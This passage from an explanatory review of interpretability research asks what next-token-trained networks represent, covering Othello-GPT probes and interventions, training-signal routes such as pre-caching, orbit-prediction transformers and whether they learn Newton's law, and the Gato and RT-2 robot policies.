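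Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors relative to the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also leaves out a legal one, so 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 positions. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board could not arise in any legal game, so it could not have appeared in training. The predictions for these boards averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention.

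Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method. They added their linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. This changed a disc's colour with an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the added direction. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

These experiments show that the encoded board influences the predictions, but other computations may also influence them. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the encoded board still changed the predictions in this phase, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses several mechanisms in parallel.

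### Squares that do not matter yet

The legal moves depend on the board, so it makes sense for the network to encode the squares that determine them. But the probes also recover the state of squares that do not affect the next move.

In one possible position, five squares run along an edge of the board from a corner. The first two hold discs of the player about to move, the third holds an opposing disc, and the last two are empty. The player may move to the fourth square because this traps the opposing disc between the new disc and the one on the second square. The move would be legal for the same reason if the corner disc belonged to the opponent. If no other line through the corner matters either, the colour of the corner disc makes no difference to the next token.

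The colour of the corner disc can matter one move later. Once the player has taken the fourth square, squares two to four all hold the player's discs. The opponent can then trap all three by moving to the fifth square, but only if the corner disc is the opponent's.

This does not force the network to encode the corner early, because a transformer can reread the whole list of moves at every position and work out the corner's colour only when it affects the prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask why networks encode such features anyway. They call a feature useless at a position if some optimal predictor of the next token does not use it. For Othello, they count an occupied square as useless if changing the colour of its disc would not change the set of legal moves.

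### Three routes for the training signal

The explanation depends on how training assigns credit. The gradient measures how a small change to each parameter would change the loss, which sums the prediction errors at all positions in the game. The activations at one position can therefore receive a training signal from more than the next token.

Rofin and colleagues divide the gradient into three parts according to how each relates to r, the network's activations at a given position i and layer k.

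*Direct learning* comes from the prediction made at position i itself. If r contains something that improves this prediction, the gradient strengthens it.

*Pre-caching* comes from the losses on later predictions. Later positions can read r through attention, so their losses send a gradient back through attention to whatever computed r. In the example, the corner's colour could be useful to compute now because a later position will read it.

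*Circuit sharing* comes from all the computation that does not pass through r. Because the network uses the same parameters at every position, training them to compute the corner's colour at positions where it affects the next move may also make them compute it at positions where it doesn't.

Write L_j for the loss of the prediction made at position j. Let L_j with the superscript "sg" (for "stop-gradient") be the same loss with r treated as a constant, which removes every gradient that passes through r. The parts are then

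$$\nabla L_{\text{direct}} = \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} = \sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{shared}} = \sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

The attention mask keeps predictions before position i from depending on r. Adding the three parts cancels the stop-gradient terms and leaves the whole gradient, so these routes account for all of the training signal.

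### Blocking the routes

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced the idea of pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. They contrast it with breadcrumbs, which are features the network computes for the current prediction that happen to be useful later. To separate the two, they devised myopic training, which blocks the gradient from each position's loss to the activations at earlier positions. The network can still use those activations at later positions, but training no longer shapes them for that purpose.

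In one test, a small transformer had to output a sum of sines of the previous ten inputs. The easy method is to compute each sine when its input arrives, even though it doesn't help with the current output, and add the sines up later. When every output required the sum, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.0074, while myopic training reached 1.26, the same as a model that always outputs zero.

Rofin and colleagues combined myopic training with untied training, which blocks circuit sharing by using one set of parameters up to a chosen position and a separate set after it. The later set can still read the earlier activations, so unless training is also myopic, losses at later positions can still shape those activations through attention.

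They tried these variants on two small tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In Majority, the sequence starts with ten random tokens and continues with tokens drawn from whichever were most frequent among those ten. The feature is the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, the continuation is drawn from the tokens that most often followed A in the random part, and the feature is whether the previous token was A. Neither feature helps predict the random tokens.

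The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the first token after the random part, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 99 |
| Untied | 100 | 100 |
| Myopic | 100 | 76 |
| Myopic and untied | 96 | 76 |

Conditioned Majority needs two steps of attention. The first layer has to mark each token that follows an A, and the second has to collect the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next token at the position where the network makes it, so the network can learn to make it only through pre-caching, not through parameter sharing. In Majority, the most frequent token becomes directly useful after the random part, and shared parameters let the network use what it learns there at earlier positions.

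Probe results on the random part fit this account. In both tasks, probes recovered the feature least reliably from networks trained with both routes blocked, and reopening either route improved recovery.

### Where Othello's training signal comes from

Rofin and colleagues also measured how much each route contributed during an ordinary training run. They trained a six-layer network on about 5 million random Othello games and fitted linear probes to the finished network. They then repeated the training run with the same starting parameters and order of games. At each step, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the encoding of a square towards its final form.

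In symbols, let w be the direction a probe uses for a square, θ the current parameters and θ* the final ones. The remaining mismatch R and the influence I of a gradient part G are

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle w, r_\theta\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2, \qquad I(G) = \langle \nabla_\theta R,\, G\rangle$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a positive influence means this part reduces the mismatch. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence summed over training, separately for squares that affect the next legal moves and squares that don't.

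| Route | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the interval for direct learning includes zero, while the intervals for pre-caching and circuit sharing are both above zero. The network therefore gets a signal to encode these squares, though not clearly from the next prediction. The combined influence is weaker than for squares that do affect the move. The probes recovered the irrelevant squares less well at every layer, with a wider gap in deeper layers.

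For irrelevant squares, most of the signal seems to come from circuit sharing (using the same parameters at every position), more than from pre-caching (preparing for later moves). The midpoint of the interval is about 6.4 for circuit sharing and about 1.8 for pre-caching.

The measurements come from a single training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs. Rofin and colleagues measured only the 16 central squares, at every fourth move, to save computing time, and they describe the results for individual positions as noisy. The activations of a myopic Othello network they also trained encoded the board much less well. This supports a role for pre-caching, but the myopic network was also worse at predicting moves, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

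Even with these limits, the results count against the common inference that a model trained to predict the next token represents only what it needs for that prediction. The inference fails because the parameters that encode the current position also receive a training signal from every other prediction in the sequence. The network still encodes the features needed to predict the next move more reliably than other features. Rofin and colleagues offer this as an explanation for a finding by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that Othello networks tend to blur the distinction between boards with the same legal next moves.

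The same account helps explain why the star-graph networks failed. Training on later predictions can lead a network to compute something early only if those predictions depend on it, and the copying shortcut removed that dependence.

### Pre-caching in language models

The evidence from text is more mixed. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small language models such as GPT-2, though it became more important in larger ones. Rofin and colleagues found a large effect in very small models trained on simple children's stories, where the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The studies used different models and data, and the story models trained for only 1,000 steps, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

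In the story models, myopic training barely affected how well probes could read grammatical features such as parts of speech, which the networks acquired mostly through direct learning. The networks' representation of a word's distance from the start of the story depended more on pre-caching in the middle layers.

Retraining a large model this way would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues studied only the finished version of Google's Gemma 2, which has about 2 billion parameters. They removed one internal feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features tied to code and formal structure were unusually common both among those that affected almost only the next token and among those that mostly affected later ones.

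They also tested whether the features that mostly affect later tokens explain why a language model's current activations partly predict its future tokens. These features contributed less to these predictions than the others did. So in Gemma 2, activations that predict upcoming words are weak evidence of planning, because the features that help with the next word may also help with later ones.

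## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

A good predictor of Othello moves has one obvious thing to represent, the board, but a good predictor of planetary motion could represent either the shape of the orbit or the force that produces it. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler showed that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and this geometry is enough to predict where the planet will go next. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force proportional to the product of the masses of the sun and the planet and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. His laws also apply to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer trained on simulated orbits had learned Newton's law or only how to continue an orbit.

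### Orbits as tokens

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny, so every orbit was an ellipse. Each training sequence lists the positions of the bodies in one solar system at intervals of a week or six months, and a token at the start gives the interval.

To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 equal bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the earth to the sun). Each bin is about 0.014 AU, or two million kilometres, wide. They also tried continuous coordinates with a squared-error loss, but binned coordinates with cross-entropy worked better.

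The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the quantities it predicted (R² above 0.9999). Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that leaves every planet where it was. When the network generated the whole trajectory, its error a hundred steps ahead was still about 1,000 times smaller than the baseline's.

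### The inductive bias probe

The Othello researchers looked for the board in the network's activations. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues instead tests how a network generalises after further training on very little data. A small dataset doesn't determine the outputs for most inputs, so the network's predictions for those inputs show which features it relies on. A network with a Newtonian world model should base them on masses, positions and velocities.

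The test has four steps:

1. Researchers postulate a world model, which consists of a set of states and a rule φ that assigns a state to every input sequence.
2. They generate many small datasets in which the correct output depends only on the state.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained network on each dataset.
4. They compare the copies' outputs on inputs outside those datasets.

The simplest example, called a lattice, is an agent that starts at position 1 on a line with up to five positions. The tokens are "left", "right" and "stay". The sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. Each small dataset gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. If the network generalises by position, each fine-tuned copy should give both sequences the same label. Across many datasets, the copies should also often give different labels to sequences that end at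 different positions.

Write m_D for the network after fine-tuning on dataset D, and x and x′ for two inputs. The two scores are

$$\text{respecting state} = \Pr\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \,\big|\, \varphi(x)=\varphi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = \Pr\big(m_D(x)\neq m_D(x') \,\big|\, \varphi(x)\neq\varphi(x')\big)$$

where the probabilities run over datasets and pairs of inputs. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a network that gave every input the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states.

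For orbits, the state consists of six continuous numbers: two masses, a relative position and a relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose outputs were random linear functions of the state. They compared the fine-tuned copies with an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The transformer's outputs for two inputs should have been close together whenever the oracle's were, but the transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

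### Wrong forces and wrong laws

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict force vectors on orbits in our solar system. They gave it the true vector at 1% of the points, and its predictions at the others were poor. An oracle that averaged the force vectors at the two labelled points with the most similar true states did well, so the labels contained enough information for a learner that generalises by state.

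In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five random samples, which they call galaxies, gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass. Three of the five formulas did not include the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on the oracle's predictions.

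Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network. A simpler explanation is that no short formula fits the predictions, so the search returns a different poor fit each time. Either way, the network did not use Newton's law to generalise.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path gives almost no information about that mass, because light and heavy planets follow the same orbit around a much heavier star. The oracle received the mass directly, while the transformer had to infer it from two force values per test orbit. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because when Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, which both move noticeably, the search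 returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r), where r is the distance.

### Positions grouped by their next moves

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on the lattice and on Othello, with five network architectures. After next-token training, the networks' top predictions were always legal on the lattice and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello, but the networks' inductive bias scores were much weaker. The paper's table also includes a transformer that learned the small datasets without any next-token training.

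| Network | Lattice: respects | Lattice: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer, no next-token training | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

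In Othello, next-token training made the transformer worse at distinguishing states and left its score for respecting state unchanged. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by their legal next moves. On the five-position lattice, for example, all three tokens are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, so predicting the next token doesn't require telling these positions apart.

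To check this, they split the score for distinguishing states into two. The transformer scored 0.625 at distinguishing Othello boards with different legal moves and 0.458 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves. On the lattice, the two scores were 0.710 and 0.626. All five architectures showed the same gap. When the team fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got squares wrong but the set of legal moves right.

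This result need not conflict with the linear probes that recovered 99.6% of Othello squares, because the two tests measure different things. A linear probe is trained on many labelled boards and can find whatever direction encodes a square. The inductive bias probe supplies 100 examples with arbitrary labels, so it shows which features fine-tuning uses most readily. The result is also consistent with the weaker training signal that Rofin and colleagues measured for squares that don't affect the next move.

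Despite the low scores in the table, next-token training gave the networks usable information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained the pretrained networks to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

### Neighbouring positions as unrelated tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. Their first objection is to the bins. A planet at x = 1 AU falls into bin 3,570, and a planet slightly further out falls into bin 3,571. The network represents each bin by its own vector of 768 numbers, which start at random values, so the vectors for these neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as the vectors for opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins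 are next to each other.

Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and fitted a linear probe to these vectors. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, even though the network had been trained on 20 billion tokens. The fit weights all bins equally, which gives a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. Points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

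Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker, because computing an inverse-square force requires knowing the distance. That is too strong for this network, which predicted positions very accurately and so must have recovered them somehow. The probe looked only for linear encodings in the input vectors, and later layers could extract the position in other ways. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might be stored nonlinearly, but show that other settings can produce a good linear map.

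They studied these settings on a simpler problem, in which small transformers predicted sine waves cut into bins. Over a range of vocabulary sizes V and numbers of training tokens D, the map's error followed

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Lengthening the vectors helped only up to about eight numbers per token.

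This relation can't explain the 0.86 by itself. With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it would give an error of about one ten-millionth, but the actual error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues' larger runs help explain the difference. With 7,000 bins, improvement slowed sharply as the data approached 100 million tokens, while cutting the vocabulary to 128 bins improved the map greatly. All the runs used cross-entropy loss, so this improvement came from the change in encoding.

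### Predicting coordinates instead of bins

The network can also work without bins. It then receives coordinates as continuous numbers and outputs the next position, and training minimises the squared distance between that output and the true position. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than using tokens, and Liu and colleagues investigated why.

The simplified dataset had one planet per trajectory and the same star throughout. The network received 50 points and generated the next 50. Its first errors were small, but they built up until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew off into space. Bins limit this growth because every output must be one of a fixed set of positions.

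Their remedy was to add random noise to the positions in the input during training, while keeping the target exact:

$$\tilde r_t = \vec r_t + \sigma\,\vec\epsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \big\| f_\theta(\tilde r_0,\dots,\tilde r_t) - \vec r_{t+1} \big\|^2$$

Here r_t is the planet's true position at step t, r̃_t is the noisy version that the network f_θ receives, ε_t is random noise and σ sets its size. Ordinary teacher forcing trains the network only on perfect histories. Adding noise also teaches it to predict the right position from slightly wrong ones, as it must when generating. A noise level of 0.1 gave the most accurate trajectories. Less noise did not stop the errors from growing, and more noise hid too much of the orbit.

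Regression with the best noise level was more accurate than classification with the best vocabulary at every amount of training data tested. Without noise, regression could do worse than the best classifier when there was a lot of data, which probably explains why Vafa and colleagues preferred tokens.

However, this comparison changes the loss as well as the encoding. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the correct bin, so it doesn't matter whether the remaining probability goes to neighbouring bins or distant ones. Squared error penalises a distant guess much more than a near one. On noiseless orbits both losses have the same ideal predictor, because there is only one correct next position, but they penalise imperfect predictors differently. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from continuous inputs alone.

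### Two positions or a hundred

Removing the bins did not produce a Newtonian network. For that, Liu and colleagues had to restrict how far back it could look. Newton's laws need only the recent past. If Δt is the time between observations and is short, then

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \vec a_t = -GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}$$

where a_t is the acceleration due to gravity, G is the gravitational constant and M is the star's mass. Without gravity, the planet would simply repeat its last movement. Gravity adds a correction that depends on where the planet is. Two positions are therefore enough if the star's mass is known. With a hundred positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the past points and continue along it.

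Liu and colleagues trained regression networks with different context lengths (the number of past positions used for each prediction). They fitted linear probes for the force and properties of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes and the direction of its closest point to the sun. The table gives the approximate R² at the best layer.

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
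| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context grew, the force became steadily harder to recover and the ellipse easier. Both networks contained both kinds of information, since even the weaker scores are around 0.9. Longer contexts also gave more accurate trajectories, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise. So training for more accurate prediction would not have moved the long-context network towards Newton's law.

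This is the clearest evidence in the exchange that the objective does not determine what a network represents. The loss was squared error at every context length, and a network could predict accurately either by fitting an ellipse or by computing a force. The context length determined which quantities the network encoded most precisely. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, the blog post that accompanies the paper, Liu compares predicting orbits without the law of gravity to catching a ball, which people do without solving Newton's equations. He suggests training on more varied tasks, because fitting ellipses fails for chaotic motion while Newton's laws still hold.

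The post also says that Vafa and colleagues' transformer had learned Kepler's laws. That is a plausible guess, but the evidence for ellipses comes from regression networks trained on the simplified orbits. The result for two positions may not hold for the original data either, because Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass. Two positions are not enough to determine that mass, so a network limited to them could not predict the next position accurately.

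### Would the force representations pass the original test?

Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what a network does after fine-tuning. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) replicated the original orbit experiment and tried both. A linear probe on the unchanged network predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 on 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so the force was easier to decode linearly from the network's activations than from the coordinates. Fine-tuning the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had done, gave an average correlation of 0.05.

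Internò and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning damaged the representations it was supposed to measure. In the deeper layers, it weakened the encoding of speed and distance from the star but left the encoding of mass intact. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. In a supernova simulation, they found the reverse problem, with full fine-tuning apparently teaching the networks the explosion's internal energy from the new labels. For networks that predicted the explosion badly, linear probes reached correlations of only about 0.2 with this quantity, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71.

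This makes a failed fine-tuning test weaker evidence that a network has no representation of force. It also counts against the claim in the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* that no world model can be learned without spatial smoothness. But it does not refute Vafa and colleagues' claim about inductive bias, because a network that loses its information about distance when trained a little on forces does not readily generalise by Newton's law.

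As with Othello, a high probe score alone does not show that the network uses the force to make its predictions. By the equation above, the x and y components of the force are roughly linear combinations of the next position and the last two. A linear probe could therefore recover these components from any accurate predictor that keeps those positions in its activations, however it makes its predictions.

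Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that a probe can fit the data better yet have less effect on the model's output when used to change its activations. They probed the language model Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the years better than one with a penalty on large weights. But when they replaced the activation along the least-squares probe's direction with the value for another person, the model's predicted decade hardly changed. The same replacement along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved the error relative to the other person's decade.

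The same doubt applies to the ellipse representations. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the next state of a planet under an inverse-square force. They could read the orbit's energy, which for a given star determines the length of the ellipse's long axis, from the network's activations with an R² of 0.80. But when they replaced the value along the energy direction with the value from another orbit, the change in the predicted next state had a correlation of −0.02 with the change in energy. This network received the planet's full current state, so it had less use for the ellipse than a network that must work from past positions. Overwriting one direction can also miss copies of the same information elsewhere in the activations.

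The two-position network would probably pass only part of the original test. Its training orbits all had the same star, so the force depended only on the planet's position. That data doesn't show how force varies with mass, so fine-tuning would have to teach the network this before a formula search could find Newton's full law. The network has a better chance on the solar-system test, which has one star and where the researchers scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of one, so that only direction and relative distance matter. Even there, fine-tuning might damage the network's representation of force. Editing the activations, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, would avoid that problem. If the network uses the force it encodes, changing the encoded force should move the predicted position by the amount Newton's law implies.

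## Gato and RT-2: robot actions as tokens

A robot policy is a function from observations to actions. When it predicts an action token, the robot carries out that action, so the prediction affects the world, unlike a network's prediction of a planet's position. Gato (2022) and RT-2 (2023) were two early large policies that produced robot actions as tokens, and both learned by next-token prediction on recorded behaviour. Gato started from random weights and trained mostly on simulated control tasks, while RT-2 started from a model already trained on images and text from the web. RT-2 could follow instructions about symbols and objects that its robot recordings never covered, which makes it a good test of how much the objective explains.

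### One sequence for every task

Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks at once. About 85% of the training mixture was control data and the rest was text and images. Most of the control data came from expert reinforcement learning agents, each trained in one environment, such as an Atari game. The researchers recorded these agents and kept the episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's score. Gato learned to predict the recorded actions from what the experts had observed, a method called behaviour cloning, and never trained on rewards.

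Every time step in Gato's control sequences consists of the observation, a separator token and the action, in that order. In one task, a robot arm with two cameras stacks a red block on a blue one. Each camera image of 128 by 128 pixels gives 64 patches, so the two images take up 128 positions. The joint readings follow, on a logarithmic scale that gives small values finer bins. Five action tokens for the arm's movement and the gripper come after the separator. The mask leaves only these five in the loss, which is fewer than one position in 25. Gato's window of 1,024 tokens holds at most seven such steps, or about a third of a second at the robot's 20 steps per second.

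Different tasks can look alike, so a demonstration in Gato's prompt shows which one to perform. To prepare Gato for this, the researchers placed part of another episode of the same task before a quarter of the training sequences. The demonstration also protects against an error that can occur when the model's own earlier actions become part of its input. Recorded actions are evidence of which task the expert was doing, and the model wrongly treats actions it sampled itself as the same kind of evidence. It can then end up performing the wrong task.

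On the real robot, Gato output all five action tokens at once, because generating them one by one would have been too slow. To make this possible, Reed and colleagues set the action tokens in the input to zero during training. This is essentially the teacherless training from the star-graph experiment. But if an expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a network that samples each part of the movement separately can, in principle, combine parts of both.

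### What Gato learned and what carried over

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It averaged 93.2 in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and 68.0 in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a wrong push can be impossible to undo. In the main set of Atari games it averaged only 30.9. On simulated bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite, it averaged 63.6 when given the body's state as numbers and 26.3 when given images. The loss function was the same in both cases, but the recordings came from different agents.

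Gato beat the average human at 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44, which was every game where the recordings included better-than-human play. The next-token objective therefore did not limit Gato to 23. Reed and colleagues suggest a larger network might close the gap, but they kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

"A Generalist Agent" tests transfer by leaving four tasks out of the training data and fine-tuning a smaller, 364-million-parameter version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. It compares models first trained on all the training data, on data from the same domain only, or on text and images only with a model that starts from random weights.

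| New task | Effect of the starting point |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | All data did best, then same-domain data; text and images gave no benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated arm | All data did best, then same-domain data; text and images made it worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Same-domain data was enough; text and images also helped |
| Atari boxing | Random weights seemed to do best |

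Learning to caption photographs helped on the apple task, perhaps because its images look fairly natural. The first two tasks required no image processing.

On the real arm, pretraining made a large difference. All the stacking episodes in Gato's training data showed a red object being stacked on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of blue on green, which took under three hours to collect, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a policy trained from scratch on the new task. But in simulated stacking tests, a network pretrained only on stacking did better overall than one pretrained on all the data. Reed and colleagues suggest that Gato may not have used what it learned from text when adapting to robot tasks.

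The paper also does not report the loss on held-out data, because it did not correlate well with performance on held-out tasks. Even within one system, then, the loss that training minimised was a poor guide to how well the policy acted.

A successor, RoboCat, used Gato's transformer design but trained on robot manipulation. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, replaced Gato's image patches with 64 tokens per image from a learned codebook. This allowed them to add images to the loss:

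$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \Big[\log p_\theta(a_t \mid \text{past}) + \log p_\theta(I_{t+5} \mid \text{past})\Big]$$

Here a_t stands for the action tokens at step t and I_{t+5} for the image tokens five steps later. Bousmalis and colleagues chose five steps because images one step apart can look nearly identical. A version of RoboCat trained only on stacking and building tasks reached 88% on blue-on-green stacking, while Gato had reached 60% with the same 500 demonstrations. They report that the extra term in the loss improved performance, but they had also changed the training data and the image encoding, and now specified the task with a picture of the goal. The 28-point gain therefore can't be credited to the loss alone. On an older stacking test, RoboCat averaged 80% and Gato 78%.

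### RT-2: a motor command as the answer to a question

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) started from two vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. These were PaLI-X, with 5 or 55 billion parameters, and PaLM-E, with 12 billion. The robot data came from an earlier project, RT-1, in which 13 robots spent 17 months in an office kitchen. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) puts this data at about 130,000 episodes. The RT-1 model was a transformer with 35 million parameters and no vision-language pretraining.

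RT-2 turns an image into a movement as follows:

1. The model receives the camera image and a question in words, asking what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction.
2. It generates eight numbers, one token each. For picking up a chocolate bar, one example in the paper is 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255.
3. The first number controls whether the episode ends. The next three give the change in the gripper's position, the three after that give its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper opens or closes.
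4. Software converts each number after the first into a physical quantity. Each one stands for one of 256 equal bins. If positions could change by up to 10 cm in either direction, for example, bin 136 would mean a movement of about 0.7 cm.
5. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats. The largest model ran on a cloud service and completed one to three cycles per second.

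PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the token for 128 in ordinary text could also stand for a small movement. PaLM-E had no such number tokens, so the researchers overwrote its 256 least-used tokens to represent actions. When either model controls a robot, it can choose only tokens that stand for valid actions.

The loss for one recorded action a, with tokens a_1 to a_8, is

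$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robot}} = -\sum_{d=1}^{8} \log p_\theta(a_d \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, a_1,\dots,a_{d-1}) = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction})$$

where π is the policy. The second equality is the chain rule. Brohan and colleagues point out that next-token prediction here is the same thing as behaviour cloning. Gato's loss on actions has this form too, with its prompt and recent history in place of the single image and the instruction.

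In RT-2's main training method, called co-fine-tuning, the models continued to train on web data alongside the robot data. The web data included image captions and questions about images. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E.

### New objects, symbols and sums

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. They tested more than 200 tasks with instructions from the training data and more than 280 with new objects, backgrounds or surroundings. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

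| Condition | RT-1 | RT-2, PaLI-X 55B | RT-2, PaLM-E 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easy | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, hard | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easy | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| New backgrounds, hard | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| New environments, easy | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| New environments, hard | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of new conditions | 32 | 62 | 62 |

An RT-2 model more than a thousand times the size of RT-1 did no better than RT-1 on the seen tasks. It did better only under new conditions, where its success rate was about twice RT-1's. PaLM-E's result needs a small caveat, because its pretraining included robot images that can resemble the test scenes, though no motor commands.

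Pretraining on images alone was not enough for good performance under the new conditions. Brohan and colleagues also tested two policies built on pretrained vision networks, VC-1 and R3M, which averaged 10% and 12%. These policies were much weaker on seen tasks too, so a failure to generalise only partly explains their low scores. Another system, MOO, used a vision-language model only to mark the target object in the image, and averaged 35%.

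A second set of tests used instructions that depend on knowledge absent from the robot data. Some required the robot to recognise a symbol, for example to move an apple to the number 3 or push a can onto a picture of a heart. Others required some reasoning, for example to choose a healthy drink or move a banana near the sum of two plus one. The rest asked the robot to move a can to a particular person, such as a celebrity or someone wearing glasses.

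| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, PaLI-X 55B | RT-2, PaLM-E 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 16 | 82 | 36 |
| Reasoning | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| People | 20 | 53 | 43 |
| Average | 17 | 60 | 40 |

These tests were small, with five trials per instruction. The ten symbol instructions gave 50 trials per model, which is plenty to establish a gap between 16% and 82%. Smaller gaps are less reliable. Brohan and colleagues report that PaLM-E did better than PaLI-X on arithmetic, by 35% to 25%, and attribute this to PaLM-E's pretraining data, but the four arithmetic instructions gave only 20 trials per model, so the difference is seven successes against five.

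### Weighing data, starting weights and scale

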